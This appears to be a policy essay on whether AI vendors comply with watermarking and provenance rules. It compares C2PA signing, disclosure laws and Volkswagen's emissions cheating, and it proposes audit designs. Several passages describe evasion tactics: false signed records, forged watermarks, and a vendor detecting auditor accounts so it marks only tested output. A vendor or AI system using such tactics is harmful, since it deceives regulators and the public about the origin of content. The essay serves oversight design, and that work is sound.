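Data centres protect the signing program and its keys in many layers. Young and colleagues say the most important layer is that the administrators "are motivated and can be trusted" to make sure the service runs properly. This is a sensible assumption for a company worried about hackers. Microsoft also has an interest in that assumption because it is a founder of C2PA and a large operator of data centres, though Nikon's experience supports what Microsoft's report says about devices.

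An AI vendor whose customers want unmarked pictures may not have administrators who can be trusted to use its signing key honestly. The vendor's staff decide which pictures go to the signing service and what it records about them, and the security controls that keep outsiders from using the key don't restrict staff. If an advertising client asked for pictures without an AI label, the vendor could leave them unsigned, sign a record that mentions editing but omits AI, or falsely state in a signed record that a camera took them.

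A vendor that gains from removing provenance marks would do better to leave a file unsigned than to sign a false record. A signed record identifies the vendor and is hard to deny, so one leaked file could become evidence against it. A missing record proves very little, because platforms strip accurate records from files every day. Secure signing therefore discourages vendors from making false records but gives them no reason to make records at all.

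False signing is also harder to discover in a data centre than in a camera. Horshack could experiment on equipment he owned, whereas a vendor's customers see only the finished pictures. A customer could notice a false record on a picture they had generated, but one who had asked for the false record would have no reason to report it.

Revocation is also harder if a service signs everything with one key. Suppose it has signed 50 million pictures and 5,000 of the records are false. Revoking the certificate would cast doubt on about 10,000 accurate records for every false one. A certification authority would hesitate to do that, especially to a large customer. Separate keys for each week or product would limit the damage, as separate certificates for each camera do.

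### When the record and the watermark disagree

If a picture has both a signed record and a watermark, a checker can compare them. Nemecek, He and colleagues tested what happens when the two conflict in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and added a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They then signed each image twice, once with a record disclosing that AI had created it and once with a record mentioning only an edit in a made-up program called PhotoEditor.

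The Content Credentials website displayed the misleading version as human-edited, with no mention of AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. Each check passed because the site doesn't look for watermarks and watermark detectors don't read the record.

C2PA's implementation guidance requires software to declare the source type of content that it records as created. The misleading record avoided this requirement by describing an edit and leaving the picture's origin blank. Nemecek and colleagues are therefore only partly right to say that C2PA permits this omission.

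The proposed remedy is a program that reads both the watermark and the record, and flags a picture if the watermark indicates AI but the valid record doesn't. It classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with misleading records, 1,500 of which had first gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The detector reported a watermark if at least 192 of the 256 bits were right. An unmarked image should get about 128 right by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold was eight standard deviations above chance. Even the worst of the altered images had about 90% of its bits right.

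Perfect scores were likely in this experiment, because the researchers used one strong watermark and controlled both the signing and the detection. On the open web, a checker would first need access to the right vendor's detector. But the method should work well when someone takes one company's watermarked picture and signs it with another company's editing program. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require such programs to look for a watermark before signing.

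The comparison doesn't expose a vendor that controls both layers, because leaving out the watermark and signing a false record creates no contradiction. The program puts the picture in the same category as a genuine signed photograph. Nemecek and colleagues recognise the same danger where a weak watermark has worn off, and consider it arguably worse than a contradiction because their check can't detect it.

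A contradiction also doesn't show which mark is wrong, because someone may have forged a watermark on a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues describe a subtler trick, in which an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real news picture. The tool accurately records that it used AI, and a simple checker labels the picture AI-modified, so people dismiss it. Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show the original and mark the area that changed. A viewer could then see, for example, that the AI had removed a lamp post rather than added a crowd.

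### Getting certified, and losing the certificate

C2PA launched its conformance programme in 2025 to decide which products may sign under its official trust list. A company submits its camera, editor or AI generator. C2PA says the product undergoes a conformance and security evaluation and, if it passes, goes on a public list. The company can then get a signing certificate from a listed authority. SSL.com, one of these authorities, says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it issues certificates for real use only after C2PA has established conformance.

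The evaluation may be less demanding than it sounds. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a presentation, companies in the first phase only had to assert that they met the requirements, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found that the programme certified products without examining how they worked or reading their source code. The programme also has initially two levels of assurance, and Young and colleagues want validators to distinguish between them. A high level could show that a camera protects its key well, but not that an AI vendor signs every picture.

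The trust list contains certification authorities, not vendors. Removing an authority would harm every company with a certificate from it, so C2PA is more likely to take a dishonest vendor off the product list and have its certificate revoked. Taking the vendor off the product list wouldn't stop it from signing. If its certificate had nine months left and the authority didn't revoke it, the vendor could keep signing for nine months, or longer with validators that don't check for expiry or revocation.

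C2PA froze its earlier, temporary trust list on 1 January 2026, but content that companies signed while their certificates were valid still counts as valid under the old rules. This protects archives of honestly signed content, but if C2PA treated an expelled vendor the same way, the vendor's earlier false records would still count as valid too.

A camera maker whose credentials are revoked could lose a lot of business, because a news agency that needs signed pictures can buy another brand. The companies that run C2PA may be reluctant to impose that loss on one another. As of December 2026, Sony, which sells cameras that sign pictures, co-chairs the steering committee, whose other members include Meta and TikTok.

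An AI vendor could benefit from expulsion. Its pictures would no longer carry a record that validators trust, so a platform that ignores untrusted records would stop labelling the pictures, which would please customers who dislike labels. The vendor would still be legally required to mark its output in Europe and California, so expulsion would hurt it mainly if a regulator treated the loss of the certificate as a failure to comply.

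## Earlier disclosure rules that left the decision to the regulated party

Laws that make people disclose things against their own interest are much older than the duty to mark AI output. In three earlier cases, the regulated party kept control of an important step. Influencers have to disclose paid posts, but they choose whether to label them. New York employers have to publish bias audits of their hiring software, but they judge whether the law covers it. Carmakers have to show that their engines meet pollution limits, but Volkswagen's engineers programmed how its cars behaved during the official test. Restaurant hygiene grades leave less to the business because a public inspector does the measuring.

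### Paid posts by influencers

EU consumer law requires influencers to disclose any promotion that earns them money or other benefits. In February 2024 the European Commission and consumer authorities from 22 member states, Norway and Iceland published the results of a check on 576 influencers. Of these, 97% had posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising, according to ICPEN's copy of the announcement, *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely disclose commercial content*. The authorities selected 358 influencers for further investigation.

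The platforms had already made disclosure easy. Instagram, for example, has a "paid partnership" switch that adds a standard label. Yet 38% of the influencers didn't use such labels and instead used words like "collaboration" or a general thank-you to the brand. Only 34% of profiles showed the disclosure without the viewer having to scroll or click "read more". These figures don't measure how much worse disclosure would have been without the switch, but making disclosure easier doesn't give an influencer who wants to hide a payment a reason to disclose it.

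There is better evidence that enforcement helps. Germany tightened its disclosure rules in 2016 and began fining influencers the following year, according to the Rotman School of Management, while Spain had not yet applied such rules to social media. In *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, Ershov and Mitchell (2025) used the change in disclosure in Spain to estimate what would have happened in Germany without the new rules, and attributed the rest of Germany's change to the rules. They found that German influencers adopted disclosure terms on a substantial scale. They used software to judge from the text whether a post was sponsored, so they didn't have to rely on influencers to report it.

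Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, studied more than a million posts by 400 influencers in the United States, Brazil, the Netherlands and Germany. They, too, found differences in disclosure directly connected with national law. The Dutch and German rules on unfair advertising come from the same EU legislation, but German courts had heard many influencer cases and Dutch courts none. A trade association brought the three cases that Germany's highest civil court decided in September 2021, so enforcement there didn't depend on a regulator noticing the posts. The court said influencers shouldn't hide the disclosure among many hashtags, and should use a clear German word such as "Werbung" (advertising).

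Before that ruling, some lower courts had even said that influencers should label everything they post as advertising. That would protect influencers but leave followers unable to tell a paid recommendation from a holiday photograph. AI vendors could cause the same problem by marking every text their models have corrected, though a model would at least have worked on each marked text.

Bertaglia's results also raise doubts about how much influencers gain by hiding a payment. Sponsored posts got less engagement than ordinary ones (about 75% of the usual level, according to an earlier study that the paper cites), but properly disclosing an advertisement didn't reduce engagement any further. This suggests that a regulated party can overestimate how much disclosure will hurt it, as OpenAI may have done when it relied on a survey about a hypothetical watermark. It doesn't prove that labels have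 no effect on engagement, because influencers who disclose may have more loyal followers.

However, followers can often recognise an unlabelled advertisement because they can see the product and the sales pitch. They usually can't recognise good AI text or a realistic AI image, so a label gives them more new information and could change their behaviour more.

### Employers who judge whether the law covers them

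New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. These duties apply only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

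Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023. Each student acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes searching an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

These figures are consistent with mass disobedience but don't prove it. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software. It might use the software but give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or it might still be looking for an auditor. An employer whose notice the students didn't find might have emailed it to applicants, which the law allows. The students couldn't see such emails because they didn't apply for the jobs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds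 nothing can't tell whether an employer has broken the law.

The students' results are consistent with either low or high compliance, depending on how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered 30% of them, about 117 should have posted audits, and the 18 that did would put compliance at 15%. If it covered 5%, about 20 should have posted audits, and compliance would be around 90%. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

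Anyone who looks for OpenAI's European watermark faces the same problem, because OpenAI has not published its eligibility criteria. The watermark may also be missing for other innocent reasons, since the law exempts translation and light editing.

Employers also had a reason to withhold audits with bad results. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

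In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a bad ratio might therefore decide that breaking the disclosure law is safer than publishing evidence against itself.

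The city doesn't keep a public archive of audits, which makes missing ones harder to notice. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications, which often includes automated scoring. Some employers and auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy still had the earlier results.

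### What New York's enforcers missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June that year. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

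The department had found those 32 companies in lists compiled by Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published audits. It therefore couldn't have found employers that had published nothing by reviewing these companies' audits.

For the rest, the city relied on complaints, and it received very few, partly because its 311 hotline misdirected callers. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls, 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling can't fully solve the problem, though, because candidates who never learn that software scored them won't know to complain.

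The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve complaint handling and to use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Such evidence was bound to be scarce, because an audit could be missing for many reasons. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

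Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. More investigators could ask employers how they use their software, which student volunteers couldn't do. But the investigators would still have to argue about how much weight an employer gave to a score.

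Wright and colleagues would remove most of that argument by covering any system that produces a score or ranking from candidates' data, however the employer says it uses the result. Newer state laws remove some of it. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI for covered employment purposes, though the state has postponed the detailed rules (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. That is broader than New York's test, but the employer is still the first to judge what counts as substantial.

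### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen didn't dispute that the rules applied to its cars, and it submitted them for the official tests. In the US test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions from data such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

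The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, discovered the problem by accident. It wanted to show that manufacturers could sell cleaner diesel cars in Europe, as they appeared to do in the United States, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University. In 2013 they fitted three diesel cars with portable gas analysers and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times.

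The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road, so the standard could be met outside a laboratory. Both Volkswagens passed when regulators in California tested them on rollers, so their pollution controls weren't simply broken. These two comparisons left few innocent explanations for the Volkswagens' emissions on the road, though the engineers hadn't seen the software and didn't accuse anyone of cheating.

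The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that December, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Outside measurement had exposed the discrepancy, but Volkswagen admitted the deception behind it only in September 2015, after regulators threatened its sales by refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

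The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by telling carmakers that it would add tests to find such software, without saying what the tests would be. The EU was already working on a road test before the scandal and began requiring it for new models in September 2017. At first cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but the EU later reduced this allowance. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

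In roadside measurements since then, diesel cars approved under the road test have emitted much less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones. Manufacturers still pay for the approval tests and often conduct them, but they can no longer design a car for one known sequence of speeds on rollers.

An AI vendor could imitate Volkswagen by applying a strong watermark to text generated for a regulator's account and a weak one to text generated for everyone else. It might recognise the regulator by the payment details, the network address or a standard set of prompts. If the vendor tested its own system, as Europe's Code of Practice allows, it could manipulate the results even more easily, because it would know when a test was under way.

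### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades to restaurants in 1998. An inspector scores the kitchen out of 100, and the restaurant gets a card for its window with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. A restaurant with a dirty kitchen would rather not display a C, but it doesn't do the inspection or choose the grade. Where restaurants must display the card, a missing card is also suspicious.

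The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie published the best-known evaluation in 2003. After the cards appeared, inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue depended more on their hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-related illness also fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was among the strongest evidence that a simple public disclosure could improve health.

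The health result has not held up well. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more complete data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Illness was therefore bound to fall afterwards, and it also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The rise in scores is also questionable, because an inspector who knows that 89 means a B may be tempted to add a point.

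Ho had earlier studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. In San Diego nearly every restaurant received an A, so customers learned very little from the grades. In New York City a restaurant's score poorly predicted its next one, and the city had diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades. Even when an outside inspector makes a business disclose a result, the result may be inaccurate.

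Surveys for the Food Standards Agency have found that businesses display their food hygiene ratings much more often in Wales, where display has been compulsory since 2013, than in England, where it is optional. Inspectors in both countries use the same scale, from 0 to 5. In England, businesses with the top rating are the most likely to display it. Customers can still look up ratings that aren't displayed, because the authorities publish them online.

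Voluntary display of ratings might be enough if customers reacted strongly enough to a missing sign, but English customers evidently don't. Economists argue that restaurants with a 5 will display it, so customers will assume that any restaurant without a sign has a 4 or less. Restaurants with a 4 then gain by displaying it, and so on down the scale until only the worst show no sign. This requires customers to notice the missing sign and know that every restaurant has a rating.

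The owner of an AI-generated picture usually wants it to look like an ordinary photograph, and so has a reason to leave it unmarked. A restaurant with a rating of 5 wants to stand out, as do photographers who sign their pictures, but too few photographers sign for a missing signature to look suspicious.

### What an outsider needs to check

All of these rules depend on whether somebody other than the insider can obtain the evidence.

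| Subject | What the insider could decide | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paid posts | Whether to label the post | The post and evidence of payment |
| Hiring software | Whether the law applied | Knowledge of how the employer used the score |
| Diesel cars | How the car behaved in the test | A car and a gas analyser |
| Restaurant hygiene | In England, whether to display the rating | A legal right to enter the kitchen |
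| AI marks | Whether, where and how strongly to mark | Content of known origin and a detector |

AI marks should be the easiest of these to check. The influencer study needed authorities from 24 countries to examine 576 people, and the West Virginia engineers tested three cars. A program can generate 1,000 passages on an ordinary account and run them through a detector overnight. The result is also less open to argument than a hygiene score, because the detector applies the same threshold every time.

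Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust with a gas analyser, and Volkswagen could not stop them. But an outsider checking for a text watermark has to get the detector from the vendor, so the vendor controls both the product and the only instrument that can measure it. Signed metadata is more like the exhaust, because anyone can read it.

A restaurant also has an address, but unmarked text on the web could have come from anyone. An inspector who collected such text would be in the same position as the students in New York, and an inspector who generated the text themselves would learn nothing about what other customers received.

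Volkswagen had to put its deceptive software into every car, so once people knew where to look, independent researchers could extract the code and work out how it recognised the emissions test. An AI vendor's marking software usually stays on the vendor's own servers, so the vendor can change a setting and restore it hours later, and no customer will have a copy of the version that ran in between.

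## Designs that let outsiders check the vendor

Outsiders currently have to take a vendor's word on whether it marks all of its text, because the vendor controls the key and the detector. If the detector finds nothing in a passage that ChatGPT wrote, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI left the mark off, set the threshold too high or tested for the wrong key. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the public claims about text watermarks by what it would take to settle them. The only claim outsiders could test on a deployed system was Anthropic's statement that its watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and that statement held up.

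Cryptographers have proposed two ways to reduce dependence on the vendor. With public detection, anyone can run the detector without the vendor's permission. With public verifiability, the vendor still runs the detector and keeps the key secret, but anyone can check that the vendor computed the result correctly. Other designs rely on institutions, such as a regulator that holds the key or an auditor who poses as a customer.

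### Testing without the key

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for Claude's watermark using only ordinary requests. The audit began with a published test that asks a model to copy a sentence such as "I ate 3333" and finish it with one of four fruits. A watermark's effect on the next word depends on the last few tokens, so in a marked model the same digits should favour the same fruit however the sentence begins. The test looks for this pattern across ten openings and nine digits.

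Ten versions of the test found no watermark in text from Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks. A rule in SynthID-Text may explain this: it skips any run of tokens that has already appeared in the answer. If Anthropic's software also skips runs that appeared in the user's prompt, copying the digits turns the watermark off where the test measures it. When Desyatirikov extended the rule to prompts on an open-weight model, the test stopped detecting the watermark, although it was still active. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how its version handles prompts.

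A redesigned test made Claude assemble a 40-digit number itself. The share of answers naming Fable's most common fruit then varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that Anthropic didn't yet mark. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. The share also varied by 59 points on an unmarked open-weight model.

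Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic listed the other two models as marked. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 points to 47, in a pattern like Fable's, while Haiku 4.5's hardly changed. Sonnet's rise is fairly good evidence that Anthropic marks it, but doesn't show how much of its output carries the mark. An auditor who relied on the test might also have wrongly accused Anthropic of leaving the mark off Haiku. Outsiders need a detector to measure how often a vendor omits the mark.

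### Detectors that anyone can run

A public-key watermark uses a private key to mark text and a matching public key to detect the mark. Fairoze and colleagues proposed an early version for language models. In their scheme, the vendor computes a digital signature and hides it in the text one bit at a time, redrawing words until a public formula converts them to the next bit. A random draw gives the right bit half the time, so each bit takes two draws on average. Anyone can read the bits back and check the signature, but only the vendor can make a new one.

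At one bit per token, a 512-bit signature would fill 512 tokens, or about 380 words, and a single wrong bit would invalidate it unless the text also carried error-correcting data. *VOW* notes that schemes that embed signatures in text often need hundreds of tokens, which rules them out for short answers.

In *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the vendor signs a 32-bit code and publishes it in a registry instead of embedding the signature in the text. A public formula produces 96 yes-or-no questions about the code, such as whether bits 3, 11 and 20 add up to an odd number. Every possible next token counts as a vote on one question, and the generator is more likely to choose tokens whose votes match the code. The detector compares the majority answer to each question with the registered codes, so a few wrong votes have little effect.

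In tests on 30 prompts with 2,000-token answers, the detector accepted every unedited text and at least 29 of the 30 after each of eight kinds of edit. With 500-token answers, deleting a tenth of the tokens at random reduced the number accepted to 24 of 30. The generator needed about three draws per token for the longer answers and four for the shorter ones.

The detector also rejected all 90 control texts, which is hard to explain. Unmarked text should agree with about half of the registered answers by chance. Fu and colleagues set the threshold at 50% agreement, so about half of the controls should have passed. At a threshold of 30%, nearly all should have passed, yet the detector still rejected every one. Someone needs to find the reason before anyone relies on these results. The prototype also uses a placeholder for the step that would let outsiders check votes without the private key.

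The scheme would be hard for a teacher to use on a suspicious essay, because the detector needs details of how the text was generated, including the prompt. The scheme also gives the vendor another way to prevent detection, by leaving a code out of the registry.

Public detection would let a researcher generate text on an ordinary account and test as much of it as they liked for the mark, without the vendor's permission or knowledge. But it can't identify the source of a text that was never marked.

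Vendors object that open detectors help forgers. Ko and Kim tested this on images by giving an attacker full access to six existing detectors. The attacker made unmarked pictures pass as marked every time, after an average of 2 to 22 tiny adjustments depending on the watermark. But forgery by outsiders is much less of a problem for an auditor looking for missing marks, who already knows where the content came from. A vendor could give auditors unlimited access and everyone else a few checks a day. Keeping the detector secret also does little to stop people from removing text watermarks, since they can rewrite the text without it.

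### Proving that the detector ran correctly

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) lets the vendor keep its key and detector but requires it to prove its results. The vendor does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing a secret number used in it.

The vendor first publishes a hash of its watermark key, which commits it to that key. When someone submits a passage, the vendor counts how many tokens agree with the key and returns the count with a proof that it used the committed key and followed the published procedure. For 2,000 tokens, producing the proof took about 30 seconds with Kirchenbauer's watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. Checking a proof took less than two seconds. Proofs can be produced fast enough for a disputed essay or an audit, but too slowly for checking everything on a large website.

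Duan and colleagues replaced the formulas that assign random numbers to tokens with ones that are easier to prove. Google and Anthropic would probably have to change their watermarks in the same way, and the change would not help with text they had already marked.

The commitment stops a vendor from denying that its model wrote a harmful text by testing the text with a different key. It could also help to expose a vendor that leaves out the mark, because the vendor can prove a low count as easily as a high one. If a researcher generates a long passage while a regulator watches, and the vendor's own proof shows a count no higher than chance would produce, the vendor can't blame a faulty detector. The vendor could still claim to have used another key, so it should have to commit to its whole list of keys in advance. It could also refuse to run the detector, since public verifiability doesn't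 require it to.

A company may not want to send confidential documents to the vendor for checking. *VOW* hides the text from the vendor during detection and still produces a result that outsiders can check against the vendor's earlier commitment.

### Proving that the vendor embedded the mark

Ko and Kim's own scheme, PP-Mark, requires the vendor to prove the marking step itself. The kind of image generator they studied starts each picture from random noise. PP-Mark combines the prompt, the random seed, the model's name, the picture's size and a secret key into one number, which determines a pattern that the vendor adds to the noise. The vendor records the noise at 1,000 points and commits to the record. A formula based on the finished picture then selects 32 of these points, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the values there fit the pattern. If 125 of the 1,000 values were wrong, the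 check would catch at least one 98.7% of the time.

To test omission, Ko and Kim generated 100 pictures without a watermark and signed records for them as if they had one. A checker that checked only signatures accepted all 100. PP-Mark accepted none, but neither did a checker that combined the signature with an ordinary watermark score, so catching this simple kind of omission doesn't require a zero-knowledge proof.

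The proof matters when someone invents patterns until one matches the picture. With 10,000 attempts per picture, this worked against the signature-and-score checker all 100 times and never against PP-Mark. But the attacker in this test had only the key for signing records. A dishonest vendor would also have the secret watermark key, and the formal security guarantee doesn't cover attackers who have it. Such a vendor could make an unmarked picture and then search for a seed whose genuine pattern happens to match it. About 0.7% of patterns match by chance, so this would take around 140 attempts. The proof apparently wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't rerun the image generator. An auditor could prevent it by fixing the prompt and seed before the vendor makes the picture.

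Each proof takes a projected 17 seconds to make and is 2.81 megabytes. A vendor that made a million pictures a day would need about 200 processors running constantly, if each handled one proof at a time, and would produce 2.8 terabytes of proofs a day. Making proofs only on request would take less computing and storage.

The proof works only for the exact original pixels. The watermark score tolerates more change and still worked on 94 of 100 pictures after heavy JPEG compression, but like the proof, it depends on information in the picture's metadata, which platforms often strip. A picture without its proof is only unverified, so a vendor can still avoid being checked by making no claim.

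### Giving the key to someone else

A regulator or an independent laboratory could hold a copy of the watermark key and run the detector itself. The vendor could then no longer refuse awkward requests to check a text, raise the detection threshold to hide a weak mark, or see which passages people were checking.

A third party with the key could also check whether the watermark identifies customers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a vendor could give each customer a different key and trace a text by seeing which key matches, without adding anything else to the text. Outsiders could not distinguish this from one shared key. But if a laboratory used a single key to detect the watermark in passages from 50 unrelated accounts, those accounts would have to share that key. The vendor might still have added a second, personal mark, so Nemecek and colleagues want accredited auditors to examine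 how vendors assign and store their keys.

The main objection to a second copy of the key is that it gives forgers another target. A sealed hardware device could run the detector without releasing the key. The vendor could also change keys every month, so that a theft would compromise only one month's text. The detector would then have to try every key. With 24 monthly keys and a false positive rate of 1% for each, about 21% of unmarked texts would match at least one. To keep the total to about 1%, the rate per key would have to be roughly 0.04%, so the detector would need longer passages.

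It also matters who holds the key. A laboratory that the vendor selects and pays has a reason to keep the vendor happy, while a regulator does not depend on the vendor for income. Neither could recognise a text of unknown origin if it never carried a mark.

### Searchable logs

Aaronson considered an alternative to watermarking, a searchable log of everything the models write. With such a log, people can identify text that the vendor never marked. The vendor or an independent operator could run it.

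Logs can also identify text after moderate editing. A 300-word passage contains 293 overlapping eight-word sequences. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, about 10% of these sequences stay intact, so around 29 would still match the log. Eight-word sequences seldom recur by accident, so these matches would be strong evidence that the passage came from the logged text. OpenAI's watermark detector found only 17% of passages after the same amount of editing. A complete rewrite would defeat both methods.

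Duan and colleagues object that storing all of a model's text largely destroys its users' privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and trouble at work, and a log of the answers would attract hackers and police requests. The operator could instead store a hash of each eight-word sequence, with no account names, and delete the hashes after a year. This would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. For example, someone who suspected that a colleague had asked for help with a resignation letter could search for likely sentences. The operator could limit the number of searches and require each one to use a longer passage, but a hacker who stole the hashes could ignore those limits.

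A vendor can also hide output by leaving it out of the log. To make this harder, the vendor could combine each day's entries into a single published hash and give customers a receipt for every answer. In a log with a billion entries, a receipt of 30 hashes, or about one kilobyte, would prove that an answer is included. Customers who want untraceable text wouldn't complain about a missing receipt, but an auditor with an ordinary account would notice. Auditors could also compare the log with the vendor's bills. If a vendor charged API customers for 10 trillion tokens but logged only 8 trillion, it would have to explain the difference.

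### Sampling as an ordinary customer

An auditor can pose as a customer, as a mystery shopper does in a shop, and run the resulting text through the detector. At OpenAI's published rates for 200-token psychology passages (80% detection and 1% false positives), the auditor should get a positive result about 80% of the time if the company marks everything. If it leaves one passage in five unmarked, the expected rate is

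$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 64.2\%$$

An auditor can tell full marking from marking that skips one passage in five by testing about 65 passages. The auditor would expect 52 positive results under full marking and about 42 under partial marking, and could accuse the vendor at 46 or fewer. With this threshold, the auditor would wrongly accuse a fully compliant vendor about 5% of the time and catch the partial omission about 90% of the time. Detecting smaller omissions with the same error rates would require many more passages.

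| Share left unmarked | Expected positive results | Passages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.2% | 65 |
| 10% | 72.1% | About 240 |
| 5% | 76.1% | About 930 |
| 1% | 79.2% | About 22,000 |

The calculation depends on how often the detector finds a mark that is present. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, it detected only 39% of marked 200-token passages at the same false positive rate. At that detection rate, an auditor would need about 340 passages to find a 20% omission. A vendor could also hide omissions by understating the detection rate. If its detector found 80% of marked passages but it published 64%, it could leave a fifth of its output unmarked and still match the published figure. The auditor should therefore measure the rate independently, on text that the vendor generates under supervision with the watermark switched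 on.

Longer passages make omissions much easier to detect. If the signal grows with the square root of the length, as in Kirchenbauer's test, a detector that finds 80% of marked 200-token passages should find nearly all marked 2,000-token passages. Each failure then suggests a missing mark. With 230 of these longer passages, an auditor has a 90% chance of catching at least one omission even if the vendor leaves only 1% of its answers unmarked. Testing long passages won't catch a vendor that leaves the mark off only its short answers.

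It also helps if the detector reports a score and not just a verdict, as Nemecek and colleagues recommend. If the vendor weakened the watermark everywhere, all the scores would be lower than expected. If it left the watermark off some answers, the scores would form two groups, one around the level of unmarked text.

An auditor also needs a rule for unclear results. In the 65-passage test, 48 positives would be somewhat unusual whether the vendor marked everything or left a fifth unmarked. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose three verdicts for a text, "watermark supported", "not supported" and "inconclusive", with separate limits on the risk of wrongly finding a mark and the risk of wrongly ruling one out. An auditor could report on a vendor in the same way, and generate more passages when the result is inconclusive.

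Each product, region and subscription plan needs its own sample, because a vendor may treat them differently. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one group at a fully compliant vendor. The auditor should repeat any failed test with new passages before accusing the vendor.

### Keeping the vendor from recognising the audit

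None of these sample sizes helps if the vendor knows which customer is the auditor. The vendor could mark everything it sends to the auditor and less of what it sends to others, much as Volkswagen's cars fully controlled their emissions only during tests. The auditor would then see 80% positive results whether it tested 65 passages or 65,000, however much the vendor left unmarked for everyone else. Even if the vendor recognises only four-fifths of the sample, marks all of that, and leaves one passage in five unmarked in the rest, the chance of catching it with 65 passages falls from 90% to about 16%.

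A vendor could also identify auditors through its own detector. When an auditor submits a passage, the vendor can search its records for the account that generated it and treat that account better from then on. The auditor could avoid this by collecting every passage before testing any. A detector that someone else runs, or one that hides the text from the vendor, would solve the problem more thoroughly.

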